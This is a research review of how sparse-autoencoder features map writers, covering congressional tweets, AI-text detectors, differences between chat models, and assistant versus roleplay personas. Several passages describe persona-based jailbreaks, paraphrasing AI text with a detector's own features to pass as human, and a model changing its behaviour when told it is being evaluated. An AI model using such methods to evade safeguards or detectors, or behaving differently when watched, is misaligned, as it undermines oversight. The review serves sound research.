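The largest SAE-based study of human writers, *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026), compares Republicans and Democrats in the US Congress. It used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to read 190,491 tweets that members posted between 2016 and 2023. When asked for the author's party, the model was right for 64.4 percent of tweets. A linear classifier on the last token's activations did much better, reaching an AUC of 0.935 at layer 18 of 32. AUC is the probability that a random Republican tweet scores higher than a random Democratic one, so guessing would give 0.5.

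The partisan direction appears gradually. In the first five layers, the AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70. It passed 0.92 at layer 14 and changed little after that.

Subtracting the average Democratic activation from the average Republican one gave a much weaker axis, with an AUC of 0.715. Tam takes the gap as a sign that the model represents party along several dimensions. The gap could also arise because subtraction doesn't adjust for how noisy each coordinate is. Suppose the parties differ by 2 on a coordinate with a standard deviation of 10, and by 1 on an independent coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.5. Along the subtracted direction, the parties are only a quarter of a standard deviation apart, but on the second coordinate alone they are two standard deviations apart. A trained classifier can give the noisy coordinate less weight. The same problem may affect any author axis made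 by subtracting average profiles.

Tam then trained SAEs with 32,768 features on the tweets' activations, allowing 64 active features per tweet. A classifier on these features reached an AUC of 0.911 at layer 18, compared with 0.935 for the raw activations. At the final layer, both reached about 0.94. The SAE features therefore lose little of the difference between the parties at either layer. The 64 active features can differ from tweet to tweet, so this does not mean that 64 features are enough to describe partisanship. Tam suggests that the model represents party along many directions in the middle layers and fewer in later ones.

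Five of the ten features with the most weight at layer 18 respond to recognisable talking points. One responds to Republican attacks on the administration over taxes, immigration and censorship, and another to Democratic appeals for voting rights. For each of these two features, the 30 tweets that activated it most all came from one party. Another of the ten responds to heated rhetoric in general, and its top tweets are split 16 to 14 between the parties. The easily readable part of the axis therefore mostly reflects what members say rather than how they say it.

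A follow-up paper, *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), found a feature for writing style, which responds to numbered points, cited statistics and a formal, investigative tone on subjects from Afghanistan to fentanyl. Of the 20 tweets that activated it most, 18 were by Republicans and 2 by Democrats. Llama's own answers to 84 prompts were balanced, yet nearly all scored on the Republican side of the axis. The five talking-point features were inactive on every prompt. About two thirds of the average score was a constant that the SAE had learned from the tweets. Most of the contribution from active features came from the style feature, so a text's format can move its score toward one party.

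Steering gives some evidence that the model uses the partisan direction. When Tam pushed the activations towards the Democratic side, the model continued "Medicare for All would" with praise for universal coverage. When he pushed them towards the Republican side, it continued with a warning to taxpayers. Other results were irregular. For "Repealing Obamacare would", the model argued against repeal whichever way the activations were pushed. In the follow-up, steering along single talking-point features changed the text of the base model, which had no training as an assistant, but the Instruct model's answers stayed balanced. This is compatible with the earlier result, because the single features moved the partisan score far less than the full direction did.

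Tam scores single tweets and never combines them into a profile for each member, so the study doesn't provide a map of speakers. It also doesn't report keeping all of a member's tweets in either the training set or the test set. Senator Rand Paul, for example, tweets about Festivus every December, so a classifier could learn his habits from one year's tweets and recognise them in another's. Testing on members absent from the training data would show how much of the AUC reflects party rather than individual habits.

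The period also matters because the presidency changed hands twice between 2016 and 2023. A feature for attacks on the administration would presumably have been active on Democratic tweets in 2018. A fairer comparison would match tweets by date and subject, for example by using only tweets about one bill from the week of the vote.

It can also be unclear who wrote a political text, since staff often write for politicians. *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026), which does not use SAE features, looked for groups of scripted speeches that might correspond to different speechwriters and found no clear groups. It was much better at separating ad-libbed speeches from teleprompter speeches. A map of politicians could therefore reflect their use of scripts more clearly than the authorship of their speeches.

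### Author, period, genre, topic and party as axes

Topic is the easiest of these five to find and the hardest to remove. It can explain much of the separation between novels, and most of the partisan features with clear meanings are about political issues. Features reliably separate congressional tweets by party, but nobody has shown that they still do when both parties are discussing the same bill in the same week.

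There is better evidence for separating author from topic. Models recognise novelists in books they have not trained on, and classifiers can distinguish two translators of the same paragraphs. Both effects are weaker than the high accuracies on familiar books suggest, and neither study used pooled features. Genre can also be recognised in the work of new authors, and since this hardly depends on punctuation, it should be possible to separate genre from an author's smaller habits.

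These studies control for period least. Period could explain both the arrangement of the novelists around Austen and Woolf and three of the five literary axes. Researchers could test this with authors who had long careers. Arnold Bennett, one of the 27 novelists in Hicke and Mimno's collection, published two novels set in luxury hotels, *The Grand Babylon Hotel* in 1902 and *Imperial Palace* in 1930. If, on a map without the hotel features, the 1930 novel is closer to Bennett's earlier one than to other writers' novels of 1930, the map shows something about Bennett as well as the date.

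## Comparing AI-written with human-written text, and models with one another

An analyst can place a language model on a map of authors, just as they would a novelist, by collecting its texts, running them through a separate reader model and pooling the features. Most researchers in this area test only whether a person or an AI model wrote a text, but the features that distinguish AI text from human text also describe how AI models write.

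An early experiment, Aaron Scher's *Initial Experiments Using SAEs to Help Detect AI Generated Text* (2024), used GPT-2's SAE features to distinguish scientific abstracts written by GPT-3.5 from those written by humans. A classifier trained on these features was 94.4 percent accurate, compared with 92.4 percent for raw activations and 90.9 percent for counts of words and character sequences.

### Features that mark AI-written text

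In *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) ran a much more varied collection of texts through Gemma 2 2B. The collection, called COLING after the conference that hosted a detection contest, includes Reddit posts, student essays, Wikipedia articles and restaurant reviews. Its AI texts come from models as old as T5 and as recent as GPT-4o. The team summed each feature over a text's tokens and, for every second layer, trained a classifier made of many decision trees on these sums. Layer 16 generalised best. The SAE features did better than averaged activations, and at layer 16 they also beat the best earlier detector for this collection.

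The comparison with averaged activations slightly favors the SAE, because its features are summed over the text and, unlike averages, sums grow with length. Models based on T5 and T0 wrote much shorter texts than the others, so length alone is enough to identify some of the AI texts.

To find individual features that mark AI text, the team gave each one a simple cut-off and checked how well it separated the two groups. Five features worked for most modern models and many kinds of text. To interpret them, the researchers read the texts with the highest values and also steered Gemma with

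x′ = x + λ A d

where d is the feature's direction, A is its highest activation in a reference collection, and λ ranges from −4 to 4. GPT-4o then described how the generated texts changed. The results for four of the features were:

| Feature | Texts with the highest values | Effect of strengthening it |
|---|---|---|
| 3608 | Misplaced numbers, brackets and symbols, such as a list that runs on to item 90 | Overly complex sentences |
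| 4645 | Long, lively stories made of common phrases | Confident claims, even speculative ones |
| 6587 | Numbered lists and step-by-step texts | Long introductions |
| 8264 | Wordy instructions that state the obvious | Repetition of the same idea |

The two columns often disagree. Neuronpedia, a public website with automatic labels for SAE features, gives a third description, linking feature 3608 to mathematical expressions and feature 4645 to diabetes. Kuznetsov and colleagues consider these labels too narrow, but three different descriptions of one feature could also mean that none of them is right. A feature that lengthens Gemma's sentences when steered at up to four times its highest natural value may not detect long sentences in text Gemma didn't write. A better test would be to measure sentence length in the texts where the feature has high values.

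GPT-4o can also overlook a change in tone when it describes a feature's effect. Another feature helps detect AI texts about finance and responds to informal, opinionated writing. When the researchers weakened it, Gemma wrote that the first person on the Moon was Neil Armstrong, a former Navy pilot. When they strengthened it, Gemma called him "a great American hero" and added "What a cool guy!" GPT-4o described the effect as unnecessary background information, although the change in tone is more obvious.

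AI texts were easiest to detect in finance, medicine and encyclopedic writing, harder in scientific abstracts, and hardest in student essays and restaurant reviews. Kuznetsov and colleagues conclude that modern models have a recognisable default style, which a more personal prompt can hide.

Some differences between texts in the collection come from formatting rather than style. The human texts often have a space before a comma, or a comma after a line break, probably because of how other researchers processed them. GPT-4o's texts almost always contain double line breaks. Two of the best features for detecting the GPT and BLOOM model families also respond strongly to odd punctuation.

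Kuznetsov and colleagues looked for features that depend on length by comparing the longest tenth of the human texts in each domain with the shortest tenth. They listed the ten features that differed most in each domain and kept those on every list. At layer 16, only two features remained, and neither was among the best detectors. This is only weak evidence that the best detectors don't depend on length, because summing activations over a text makes almost every feature grow with length, and a list of ten includes only the largest increases.

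### A detector that gives its reasons

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* also uses Gemma 2 2B, but keeps only features with reliable labels. For each feature, a Gemini model is given the label and 50 texts and predicts how strongly each text activates the feature. The feature's score is the rank correlation between the predictions and the true values. Roughly two thirds of the features in the adapted SAEs score at least 0.7 and are kept. A logistic regression with a penalty on its weights then drops most of these, leaving about 100 that contribute to the classification of a typical text. A teacher or editor could read through these features and object to particular ones.

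The table compares this detector with others on two collections it was not trained on. COLING test is a separate part of the collection that Kuznetsov and colleagues used, and RAID covers 11 models. "Caught" is the percentage of AI texts a detector finds when it wrongly flags 5 percent of human texts.

| Detector | COLING test, F1 | COLING test, caught | RAID, F1 | RAID, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
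| Adapted SAEs, well-labelled features | 92.2 | 89.2 | 91.7 | 84.4 |
| General-purpose SAEs, all features | 88.9 | 81.8 | 92.3 | 86.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B trained as a detector | 75.2 | 53.2 | 89.3 | 74.9 |
| gram2vec | 72.0 | 33.6 | 73.5 | 43.6 |
| Binoculars | 81.4 | 59.9 | 87.6 | 79.1 |
| ReMoDetect | 86.7 | 75.0 | 67.8 | 44.1 |
| SpecDetect | 74.6 | 56.4 | 88.1 | 77.3 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 77.5 | 58.5 | 85.2 | 75.1 |

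Gram2vec, the most relevant baseline for a map of authors, uses more than 930 traditional stylistic measures, including function words, punctuation and parts of speech. It was trained on the same texts as the SAE classifiers and did far worse. This result is better evidence for SAE features than most of the classification results in earlier sections, because the test texts come from different sources than the training texts. The comparison is less fair to the last four detectors, which were not trained on COLING. The test texts are also only partly unfamiliar, since scientific abstracts, Wikipedia articles and several model families appear in both training and test data.

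The team tested the labels by editing texts. A Gemini model read the description of one feature at a time and rewrote the text to remove only that trait. If the labels are accurate, the detector's score should change by about as much as the feature had contributed to it. For the adapted SAEs, the correlation between the expected and actual changes was 0.54 on COLING and 0.80 on a collection of scientific peer reviews. The correlation was lower on COLING partly because many common features respond to full stops and sentence boundaries, which a rewrite can hardly remove.

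The peer reviews were so easy to classify that every trained classifier, including gram2vec, had an F1 above 99 percent on reviews by the model it had trained on. The strongest features help explain why. One responds to double colons after bold section headings and is active in over 54,000 reviews by GPT-4o but 11 by people. Another responds to "seem" and "seems" and is active in about 60,000 human reviews and 1,133 AI ones.

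It's debatable whether a detector should use such formatting habits. The paper treats a quirk that AI texts show in many contexts as legitimate evidence, and holds that users should be able to decide case by case whether to count it. It makes sense to draw a map of writing styles both with and without formatting features, since instructing a model to avoid headings could remove a difference based on formatting.

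### Ten chat models on the same prompts

To compare AI models, Jiang and colleagues collected answers to the same 1,000 chat prompts from ten frontier models from 2025. In one comparison, xAI's Grok-4 was the target, and the other nine included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. They turned the diffing results into short statements, which a judge model checked against every answer.

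Their main results are that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities 20 percentage points more often, and invites further interaction 46 points more often, than the next-highest of the ten models on each trait. In one example, a riddle describes eggs in a carton and then asks how many have left the basket. Grok-4 pointed out that nobody had mentioned a basket, answered under several interpretations and asked for more context.

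The 20-point figure for clarifying ambiguities is hard to match to the full list of results. In that list, the lead over GPT-5 in asking for details to clarify what the user wants is 45.6 points. The two results near 20 points are for disclaimers about reliability and for admitting a possible misunderstanding. The direction of the finding is clear, but its size depends on what counts as clarifying.

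Other models also had distinctive habits. Gemini 2.5 Pro opened with an enthusiastic phrase such as "Of course!" 50.9 percentage points more often than the next-highest model. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B used tables 38.1 percentage points more often.

For their baselines, Jiang and colleagues had a language model read the ten answers to each prompt and describe what set the target apart. They then either summarised or clustered these descriptions. The clustering baseline also found that Grok-4 invites further interaction, with a lead of 46.1 points, so finding this did not require an SAE. Across the comparisons of ten models, however, the judge confirmed a larger share of the SAE's statements, and the confirmed differences were larger on average. The baselines' statements tended to be broader, such as "flawed reasoning".

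The SAE method also used fewer tokens here. It processed 3.5 million to generate its statements, compared with 25.3 million for the summarising baseline and 27.5 million for the clustering one. About 2.4 million of the SAE method's tokens were used to build the reusable profiles. The advantage was smaller when there were only two sets of texts. For one pair of models, the SAE method used 0.7 million tokens and the baselines used 1.3 and 1.7 million. These figures exclude the judge's tokens.

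The same method can track how one company's models change over time. Jiang and colleagues looked for features that became steadily more frequent over five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, and had a judge check them. Each generation gave more nuanced answers that mentioned trade-offs or criticisms. From GPT-4.1 on, the models also offered personalised follow-ups. The team then looked for pairs of prompt and answer features that increasingly appeared together, to find changes that occur only with certain prompts. One pair suggested that models playing a character had begun to treat objects as people. On 185 new role-play prompts, GPT-5 did this almost every time.

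The new prompts matter because some of the tens of thousands of features searched will increase steadily by chance. Five unrelated values are in rising order once in 120 cases, so if the features' frequencies were noise with no ties, about 546 of the 65,536 would rise steadily. Most of these increases would be tiny, and a judge would reject many of them, but a test on new prompts is more convincing.

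### What common prompts control for

Human authors choose their own subjects, and the analyst has to match or subtract them afterwards. AI models can all answer the same questions. Suppose the profile of model m's answer to prompt p is

f_m(p) = s(p) + a_m + u_m(p)

where s(p) is what the prompt contributes to every answer, a_m is the model's general manner, and u_m(p) is whatever is peculiar to that model on that prompt. When we average over the prompts and subtract model B from model A, s(p) cancels. What remains is the difference in manner, plus the average of the peculiarities. This is the same idea as subtracting topic averages, but every model has exactly one text for every topic. A map of single answers still needs the subtraction, because otherwise ten answers about tax will sit together whoever wrote them.

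The analyst can also give the same model the same prompt twice and measure the distance between the two answers, which shows how much variation to expect by chance. Gwern proposed this reliability check. A model in a new conversation has no memory of its first answer, whereas a person may remember theirs.

Models given the same prompts can still write answers of different lengths. A longer answer has more chances to show a trait at least once, which affects both yes/no features and the judge. If newer OpenAI models write longer answers, length alone could explain some of the apparent growth in nuance. Cutting all answers to the same length would remove the closing offers of help that distinguish Grok-4, so it is better to also report rates per sentence.

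How the answers were collected and stored can also affect the comparison. The second-largest difference for GPT-OSS-120B, at 35.4 points, was garbled special characters, which could come from a fault in how the text was saved rather than from the model.

System prompts, the hidden instructions a model receives before the conversation, can matter as much as the choice of model. Jiang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 2,000 programming tasks with and without the line "[You are being evaluated]". Detailed step-by-step analysis was 22.3 points more common with the line. The line "[You are being deployed in production]" made explicit enumeration of steps 18.2 points more common. Since both lines had a similar effect, the model may have reacted to having any system prompt. If one company's model is given a system prompt and another's is not, a comparison could easily show the effect of the prompt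 instead of a difference between the models.

Decoding settings, which control how a program picks each token from the model's probabilities, also need to be the same. For example, a repetition penalty makes words less likely once they have appeared. It would presumably lower the value of feature 8264, which Kuznetsov and colleagues link to repetition, even if the model stayed the same.

The SAE itself can also distort comparisons, though less visibly. Jiang and colleagues trained theirs on chatbot conversations published in 2023, and it retrieved texts better when they resembled that data. It probably has fine-grained features for phrases that chatbots used at that time and coarser ones for human essays, which might make AI models appear more varied than people. It may have no features for habits that chatbots have developed since 2023.

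### One group or many?

A map could place all AI texts in one cluster, or each model's texts in a separate cluster. None of these studies clustered unlabelled texts to test this, but their classifier results give some indication. The peer-review experiment trained each classifier on one AI model and tested it on four others. The table shows the percentage of AI reviews that classifiers using only well-labelled features caught when they wrongly flagged 5 percent of human reviews.

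| Reader and training texts | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General reader, GPT-4o | 100 | 99.9 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| General reader, Llama 3.1 | 99.6 | 100 | 100 | 98.2 | 94.0 |
| Reader trained as a detector, GPT-4o | 100 | 87.9 | 99.9 | 73.9 | 79.8 |
| Reader trained as a detector, Llama 3.1 | 62.7 | 100 | 96.2 | 43.1 | 30.0 |

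With a general reader, a classifier trained only on GPT-4o's reviews detects nearly all reviews by the other models, so the five models share traits that separate them from human reviewers. In the lower two rows, a reader trained to detect Llama misses most reviews by Claude and Gemini, so individual models also have distinct traits. The shared traits may come partly from the assignment, since all the models wrote the same kind of review. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

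The shared style does not extend to every language model. Kuznetsov and colleagues found that their two most general features did worse than chance on older models such as Flan and T0, and they suggest that older and newer models write differently. Text length could also explain this result. T0's texts are short, so their summed feature values are low, and a simple cut-off would classify them as human.

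Newer models form a fairly coherent group when compared with people, but their habits differ by as much as 50 points when they are compared with one another on the same prompts. Closely related models seem harder to separate. LLaVA-Next, whose language model is a further trained version of Vicuna-7B, differed from Vicuna by at most 15.9 points on any of the confirmed traits. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) describes telling models apart as a matter of resolution, which depends on how similar the models are and how much evidence the text still contains. It also cites recent work showing that identifying the source model does not always carry over from one language to another.

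AI text remains largely distinguishable from human text after an ordinary paraphrase. In the study of auditable detectors, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rewrote 2,500 AI texts from each collection to sound more human, changing 14 to 24 percent of the words. At most 8.7 percent of the texts that the detectors had caught then passed as human. When the prompt listed typical AI habits to avoid, up to 31 percent passed. When Gemini was instead given the features that led to the verdict and up to three attempts, 20 to 97 percent passed, depending on the detector and the collection.

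These results provide little evidence about whether texts still group by model after paraphrasing. The paraphraser was an AI model, so a detector that still labeled its output as AI text was correct. But a GPT-4o review rewritten by Gemini may well have lost GPT-4o's habits and gained Gemini's. One could test this by having a single model paraphrase texts by several others and checking whether the rewritten texts are closer to the original models' writing or to the paraphraser's. Human paraphrases would be a useful comparison.

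### The reader model and the model that wrote the text

If a feature separates Grok-4's answers from GPT-5's, the reader model's activations differ between the two sets of answers, but the reader may not have a category for either model. For example, OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, years before GPT-3.5 existed, so GPT-2 can't have learned what GPT-3.5's writing is like. Its features still distinguished that writing from human abstracts, so general features of grammar and phrasing must have been enough.

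Newer reader models could have learned features for AI-written text during their original training. The study of auditable detectors suggests this may be true of Gemma 2, which appeared in 2024, when the web already contained a lot of such text. This would help explain why the general-purpose SAEs did so well without any adaptation, but the study leaves the question to later work. One test would be to see whether a reader with the same architecture and amount of training data does worse when trained only on text from before 2019.

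The map is even weaker evidence of what happens inside the model that wrote the text. When a repetition feature is active in Gemma as it processes a text by GPT-4o, GPT-4o need not have a corresponding feature. Kuznetsov and colleagues' steering experiments changed Gemma's writing, so they are evidence about Gemma. The same habit can also have different causes. A model may offer further help because it was rewarded for this in training or because it was instructed to in a system prompt, and the text would look the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash had identical weights with and without the line about evaluation, but a map of its answers could separate them as if they had two authors.

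*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares two models by the probability each assigns to every word of the same existing documents, which can reveal more about the models than their finished texts alone. It combines the two probabilities with a dense embedding of the word in its context and trains an SAE on the result. The SAE's features pick out kinds of passages that one model predicts better than the other. For example, larger models were better at predicting archaic spelling and dialect, while models with chat training were better at predicting some kinds of dialogue. The method also found differences between models with nearly the same average prediction error. However, probabilities are still outputs, and two models can compute the same probability through different internal processes.

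## Comparing the default assistant with roleplay personas and story characters

When a model reads its own replies, its activations are the same ones it computed while writing them. A map of its speakers based on these activations can therefore be evidence about the categories the model itself uses. Companies train chat models to answer as a helpful assistant by default, but a user can also ask for a reply in the voice of a pirate, or for a story about one. This section compares the model's activations in these cases.

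### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped 275 roles in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, using dense activations rather than SAE features. For each role, such as editor, ghost or hive, the model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, giving 1,200 answers. A judge model separated the answers in which the model fully adopted the role from those in which it still called itself an AI but showed some of the role's traits. The team averaged the middle layer's activations over each group of answers, so one role could produce two vectors. They also averaged activations over the default assistant's answers to the same questions.

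Principal component analysis of the role vectors gave a similar first component in all three models. Bards, ghosts and tricksters were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. The roles' positions on this component correlated above 0.92 between any two models. Later components were less similar across models. Explaining 70 percent of the variance required 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

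Of the first ten components, the default assistant was near an extreme only on the first. On a scale where the two outermost roles are at 0 and 1, it was 0.03 from the nearer end of the first component and between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end of each of the other nine.

The choice of vectors may have strengthened the first principal component, which describes how much the model sounds like an AI assistant. Llama's analysis had 377 vectors for 275 roles, so at least 102 roles appeared twice, once with the model calling itself an AI and once without. Each such pair adds variation of this kind. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis without principal components, as the default assistant's average minus the average of all fully played roles. The axis had a cosine above 0.71 with the first component in each model's middle layer. They recommend this definition because another model's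 first component might represent something else.

Steering shows that the direction affects what the models write. Told to be an economist and asked where it came from, an unsteered Qwen named the Alibaba laboratory that developed it. When steered away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma turned to mystical, poetic prose. A gentler intervention on Qwen and Llama only stopped activations from falling below the assistant's usual position along the direction. This cut harmful answers by nearly 60 percent on prompts that use a role to get around safety training, without lowering overall performance on four ability tests.

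The map alone is weaker evidence about the model, because it could reflect only differences between the texts. Google also released Gemma 2 27B as a base model, without assistant training. When the base model processed the trained model's answers, its first component had a cosine of 0.93 with the original one, so a model that had written none of these answers produced nearly the same map.

Lu and colleagues also steered two base models along the axis as they completed sentences such as "My job is to". Steering towards the assistant end produced more completions describing therapists and consultants, and fewer describing people with a spiritual purpose. The base models therefore already had a direction for something like a helpful professional.

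In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the assistant end when users asked for help with coding and writing, and moved away from it during therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The latest user message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variance in a reply's position, but only about 10 percent of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Apparent gradual drift may therefore be largely a response to the latest user message.

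### Role profiles built from SAE features

Demir (2026) made a similar comparison with SAE features in Persona Explorer, an interactive tool built during a five-week project. The tool uses Gemma 3 27B and an SAE with about 65,000 features at layer 40. The first principal component of the role profiles again runs from assistant-like roles to heavily roleplayed ones. Demir also examined example conversations from *The Assistant Axis* and found that some turns moved away from the assistant end.

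This extends the result, which is purely correlational, to a fourth model. That is not surprising, because mean-pooled profiles contain nearly the same differences as averaged activations. The tool also shows the features most associated with each role, so users can see why two roles look alike.

### Three settings in Gemma 3 4B

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, looked instead at which features different speakers share. They generated 42,500 samples with Gemma 3 4B, each with a reply of 50 tokens:

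| Setting | Samples | What the model received |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7,500 | An emotional message from a user |
| Roleplay | 30,000 | Such a message, plus a system prompt assigning a persona |
| Story | 5,000 | A request for a story in which a character expresses an emotion |

The four personas were Jamy, a janitor at a CD store; Jane, an English teacher; an assembly robot; and Poppy, a dog. The emotional messages came from 100 everyday passages, rewritten for 25 emotions and three targets: the model, the user or a third person. The assistant and all the personas received the same messages about the user and the third person, but messages about the model included details that fitted the persona.

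The team recorded features on the five tokens between the user's message and the reply, on "you" in the message, and on "I" in the reply, rather than pooling them over whole texts. The five boundary tokens (turn markers, line breaks and the word "model") come before the reply's first word, so the reply's style can't affect their features, which is an advantage over maps of finished texts.

Three filters then reduced the number of features:

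- A feature had to be active in at least 40 percent of samples at a boundary position, or 60 percent on "you" or "I". This threshold must apply within a setting or persona, because some surviving features are active only in stories, which are 12 percent of the data.
- The team dropped features that were about equally frequent for the assistant, each persona and stories. They measured this by entropy, which is 1 for a perfectly even spread, and the cut-off was 0.95.
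- Boundary features had to remain active in at least 40 percent of samples after changes in wording, such as "Respond as" instead of "You are". For stories, one variation gave the model an opening to continue, and the team analysed the features that failed only this variation separately.

The team also steered each feature and kept it only if a judge model found a consistent effect. Fewer than 1 percent of the original features remained, with 108 at layer 9 of 34, 225 at layer 17 and 196 at layer 22.

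A feature counts as present in a setting if its average activation there is at least half of its highest average in any setting. A feature with averages of 10 for the assistant, 6 for roleplay and 2 for stories would count as present in the first two but not in stories. The comparison leaves out features that were strongest on "you", since story requests have no matching token.

| Features present in both settings | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
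|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant and roleplay | 30 | 44 | 24 |
| Assistant and story | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Roleplay and story | 7 | 14 | 7 |
| All features compared | 101 | 206 | 188 |

The pattern also held in Llama 3.1 8B, with SAEs from a different group. At layers 7, 15 and 23, the assistant shared 45, 27 and 34 features with roleplay, but only 0, 2 and 4 with stories. Danilov and colleagues conclude that roleplay personas keep a core of the assistant's features that story characters lack. One feature in this core, linked to comforting the user, was active in at least 99.5 percent of samples for the assistant and for every persona, but in no stories.

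### Why stories may share so little with the assistant

The comforting feature illustrates a problem with the design. In the assistant and roleplay settings, a user tells the model about their feelings, but in the story setting, the user asks for a story and there is nobody to comfort. The shared features may therefore depend on the kind of message the model is answering, regardless of its persona. Rewording the prompts doesn't solve this, because the user requesting a story still expresses no feelings. A better test would use the same message in all three settings, for example by asking for a story in which a janitor receives the message and answers it.

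The entropy filter also contributes, because it removes most of the features that all the speakers share before the overlaps are counted. A feature that is active in every assistant and roleplay sample is kept only if it is active in fewer than about 17 percent of stories. The data therefore support a narrower conclusion, that among features whose frequency varies between speakers, few of the assistant's are present in stories. But the filter doesn't explain why roleplay shares more features with the assistant than with stories, since it would keep features shared by either pair.

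The rule for presence also has a weakness, because the roleplay average combines four personas. Suppose a feature averages 8 for Jane, 0 for the other three personas and 3 for the assistant. The roleplay average is 2, which is more than half of 3, so the feature counts as shared even though three of the personas lack it. Danilov and colleagues acknowledge that other thresholds could change the exact counts, and reporting the overlaps for several thresholds would show by how much.

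### How personas diverge with depth

Counting the assistant and the four personas as separate speakers avoids this averaging. All five shared 24 features at layer 9, 20 at layer 17 and 9 at layer 22. Each speaker had 53 to 58 percent of the selected features at layer 9, but 26 to 35 percent at layer 22. In Llama, the number shared by all five fell from 45 to 17 to 10.

The kinds of features also change across layers. Features that set a tone, such as "childlike", increase from 5 at layer 9 to 48 at layer 17, then fall to 36 at layer 22. Features that introduce a subject, such as dogs or heavy machinery, increase from 2 to 24 to 42 across the same layers. Early layers seem to determine what kind of text the model will write, and later layers add the persona's manner and interests.

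At layer 22, the assistant and Jane shared tone and subject features 2.03 times as often as they would if their features were independent. For the assistant and the robot, this ratio was 0.37. Yet a feature linked to being Gemma, a language model made by Google, was active in 67.7 percent of the robot's samples and only 11 percent of Jamy's. Danilov and colleagues treat this feature as part of the assistant's core, but in the robot's samples it could simply be responding to the idea of a talking machine.

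Other studies also find that personas differ most in later layers. *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, by Cintas, Rateike and colleagues, found this in dense activations, a result that Danilov and colleagues cite. *Persona Subgraphs*, by Murugan, found that the features specific to each of eight personas in Gemma 2 2B were concentrated in layers 21 to 24. Murugan emphasises how separate the personas are, as they shared only 21.3 percent of their features on average. This doesn't contradict a shared core, because the two studies selected features differently and the percentage shared depends heavily on how features are selected.

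The size of the core also depends on the number of personas, since adding a fifth while keeping the same features could reduce the number shared by all speakers but never increase it. All four personas here are friendly, whereas the 275 roles in *The Assistant Axis* include saboteurs and narcissists, who might not offer comfort. The replies stop after 50 tokens, so the counts can't show whether a persona keeps the assistant's features in a long conversation.

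### Features that switch immersive narration on

Two features at layer 9 distinguish the assistant from the other speakers especially well. The table shows the percentage of samples in which each feature was active on at least one token.

| Samples | Feature 4360 | Feature 133 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| Jane | 98.3 | 45.0 |
| Other three personas | 90.8–100 | 97.5–100 |
| Stories written on request | 100 | 100 |
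| Continuations of a given story opening | 20.5 | 100 |

Danilov and colleagues link both features to what they call Immersive Simulation Mode, in which the model writes from inside a character or scene. Feature 4360 is active on only 1 to 3 percent of tokens and is usually inactive when the model continues an existing story, so it seems to respond to the request to begin. Feature 133 stays active over whole stretches of a character's speech.

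Steering suggests that feature 133 helps produce immersive writing, whereas these activation patterns could also mean that it only detects such writing. When Gemma had to introduce itself as Lyra, an elven archivist, it normally began by describing her spectacles and velvet robe. With feature 133 pushed down, Gemma gave only a short greeting that began "Okay, hello! I'm Lyra, and I'm the archivist here."

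Feature 133 was sometimes active for the default assistant, most often when the user expressed stress (23 percent of samples) or anger (16.2 percent). It was also active with playful users. When one called Gemma a "wise digital oracle", the reply opened with a stage direction about adjusting its digital spectacles.

In Llama, a feature at layer 15 was never active for the assistant in single replies, but was active in at least 99.8 percent of roleplay samples and requested stories. In ten-turn conversations that started from 12 emotional prompts, the feature began at zero and reached the usual roleplay level by the fourth turn. In conversations that started from 12 neutral prompts, it stayed near zero.

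Gemma's feature was high from the first turn of the emotional conversations, but the team had chosen prompts that activated it. The team also told the model playing the user to maintain the emotional mood and, if anything, deepen the immersion. As in *The Assistant Axis*, it is unclear how much Gemma drifts by itself and how much it follows the user.

### What the steering experiments support

The overlaps, the divergence with depth and the percentages in the last table are correlations between features and settings. Evidence about what the features do comes from steering. Like Kuznetsov and colleagues, Danilov and colleagues scaled the steering to each feature's highest activation. They pushed every token up or down by twice that value, which is far from normal operation. For each feature, a judge model compared 72 steered outputs with 36 unsteered ones and described the most coherent change.

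Two people checked the judge's decisions about whether each of 191 outputs showed the effect. The decisions were 92 percent accurate against the first person's, and the two people agreed with each other 93 percent of the time. Both people could see the judge's description of the effect, so the check shows that the judge applied its descriptions reliably, but not that they were the best ones.

In a control experiment with 50 random directions per layer, 72, 60 and 40 percent also passed the judge's test at the three layers, so a consistent effect means little by itself. But none of the 86 directions that passed made the model behave like the assistant. We would expect three or four to do so if they had this effect as often as the selected features. The assistant effects are therefore probably specific to the selected features, although the control is small.

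Strengthening one feature at layer 9 made Gemma discuss Lyra's personality instead of speaking as her. Strengthening another at layer 17 left her in character but made her ask whether the user had any questions. Presa and de Oliveira (2026) provide some independent support in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*. Using a different SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, they found a feature that strengthened the model's helpful-AI manner when they asked about its identity.

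Adding a feature can give Lyra an assistant's habit, but that doesn't show that Jamy's kindness comes from the same feature. One could test this by removing the feature and checking whether Jamy stops comforting people. In a preliminary check by Danilov and colleagues, removing single features rarely changed the behaviour they expected it to change. They suggest that several features carry the same information. That is plausible, but the result would be the same if the features had little effect at their natural strength. The evidence that personas retain the assistant's core is therefore still mainly correlational.

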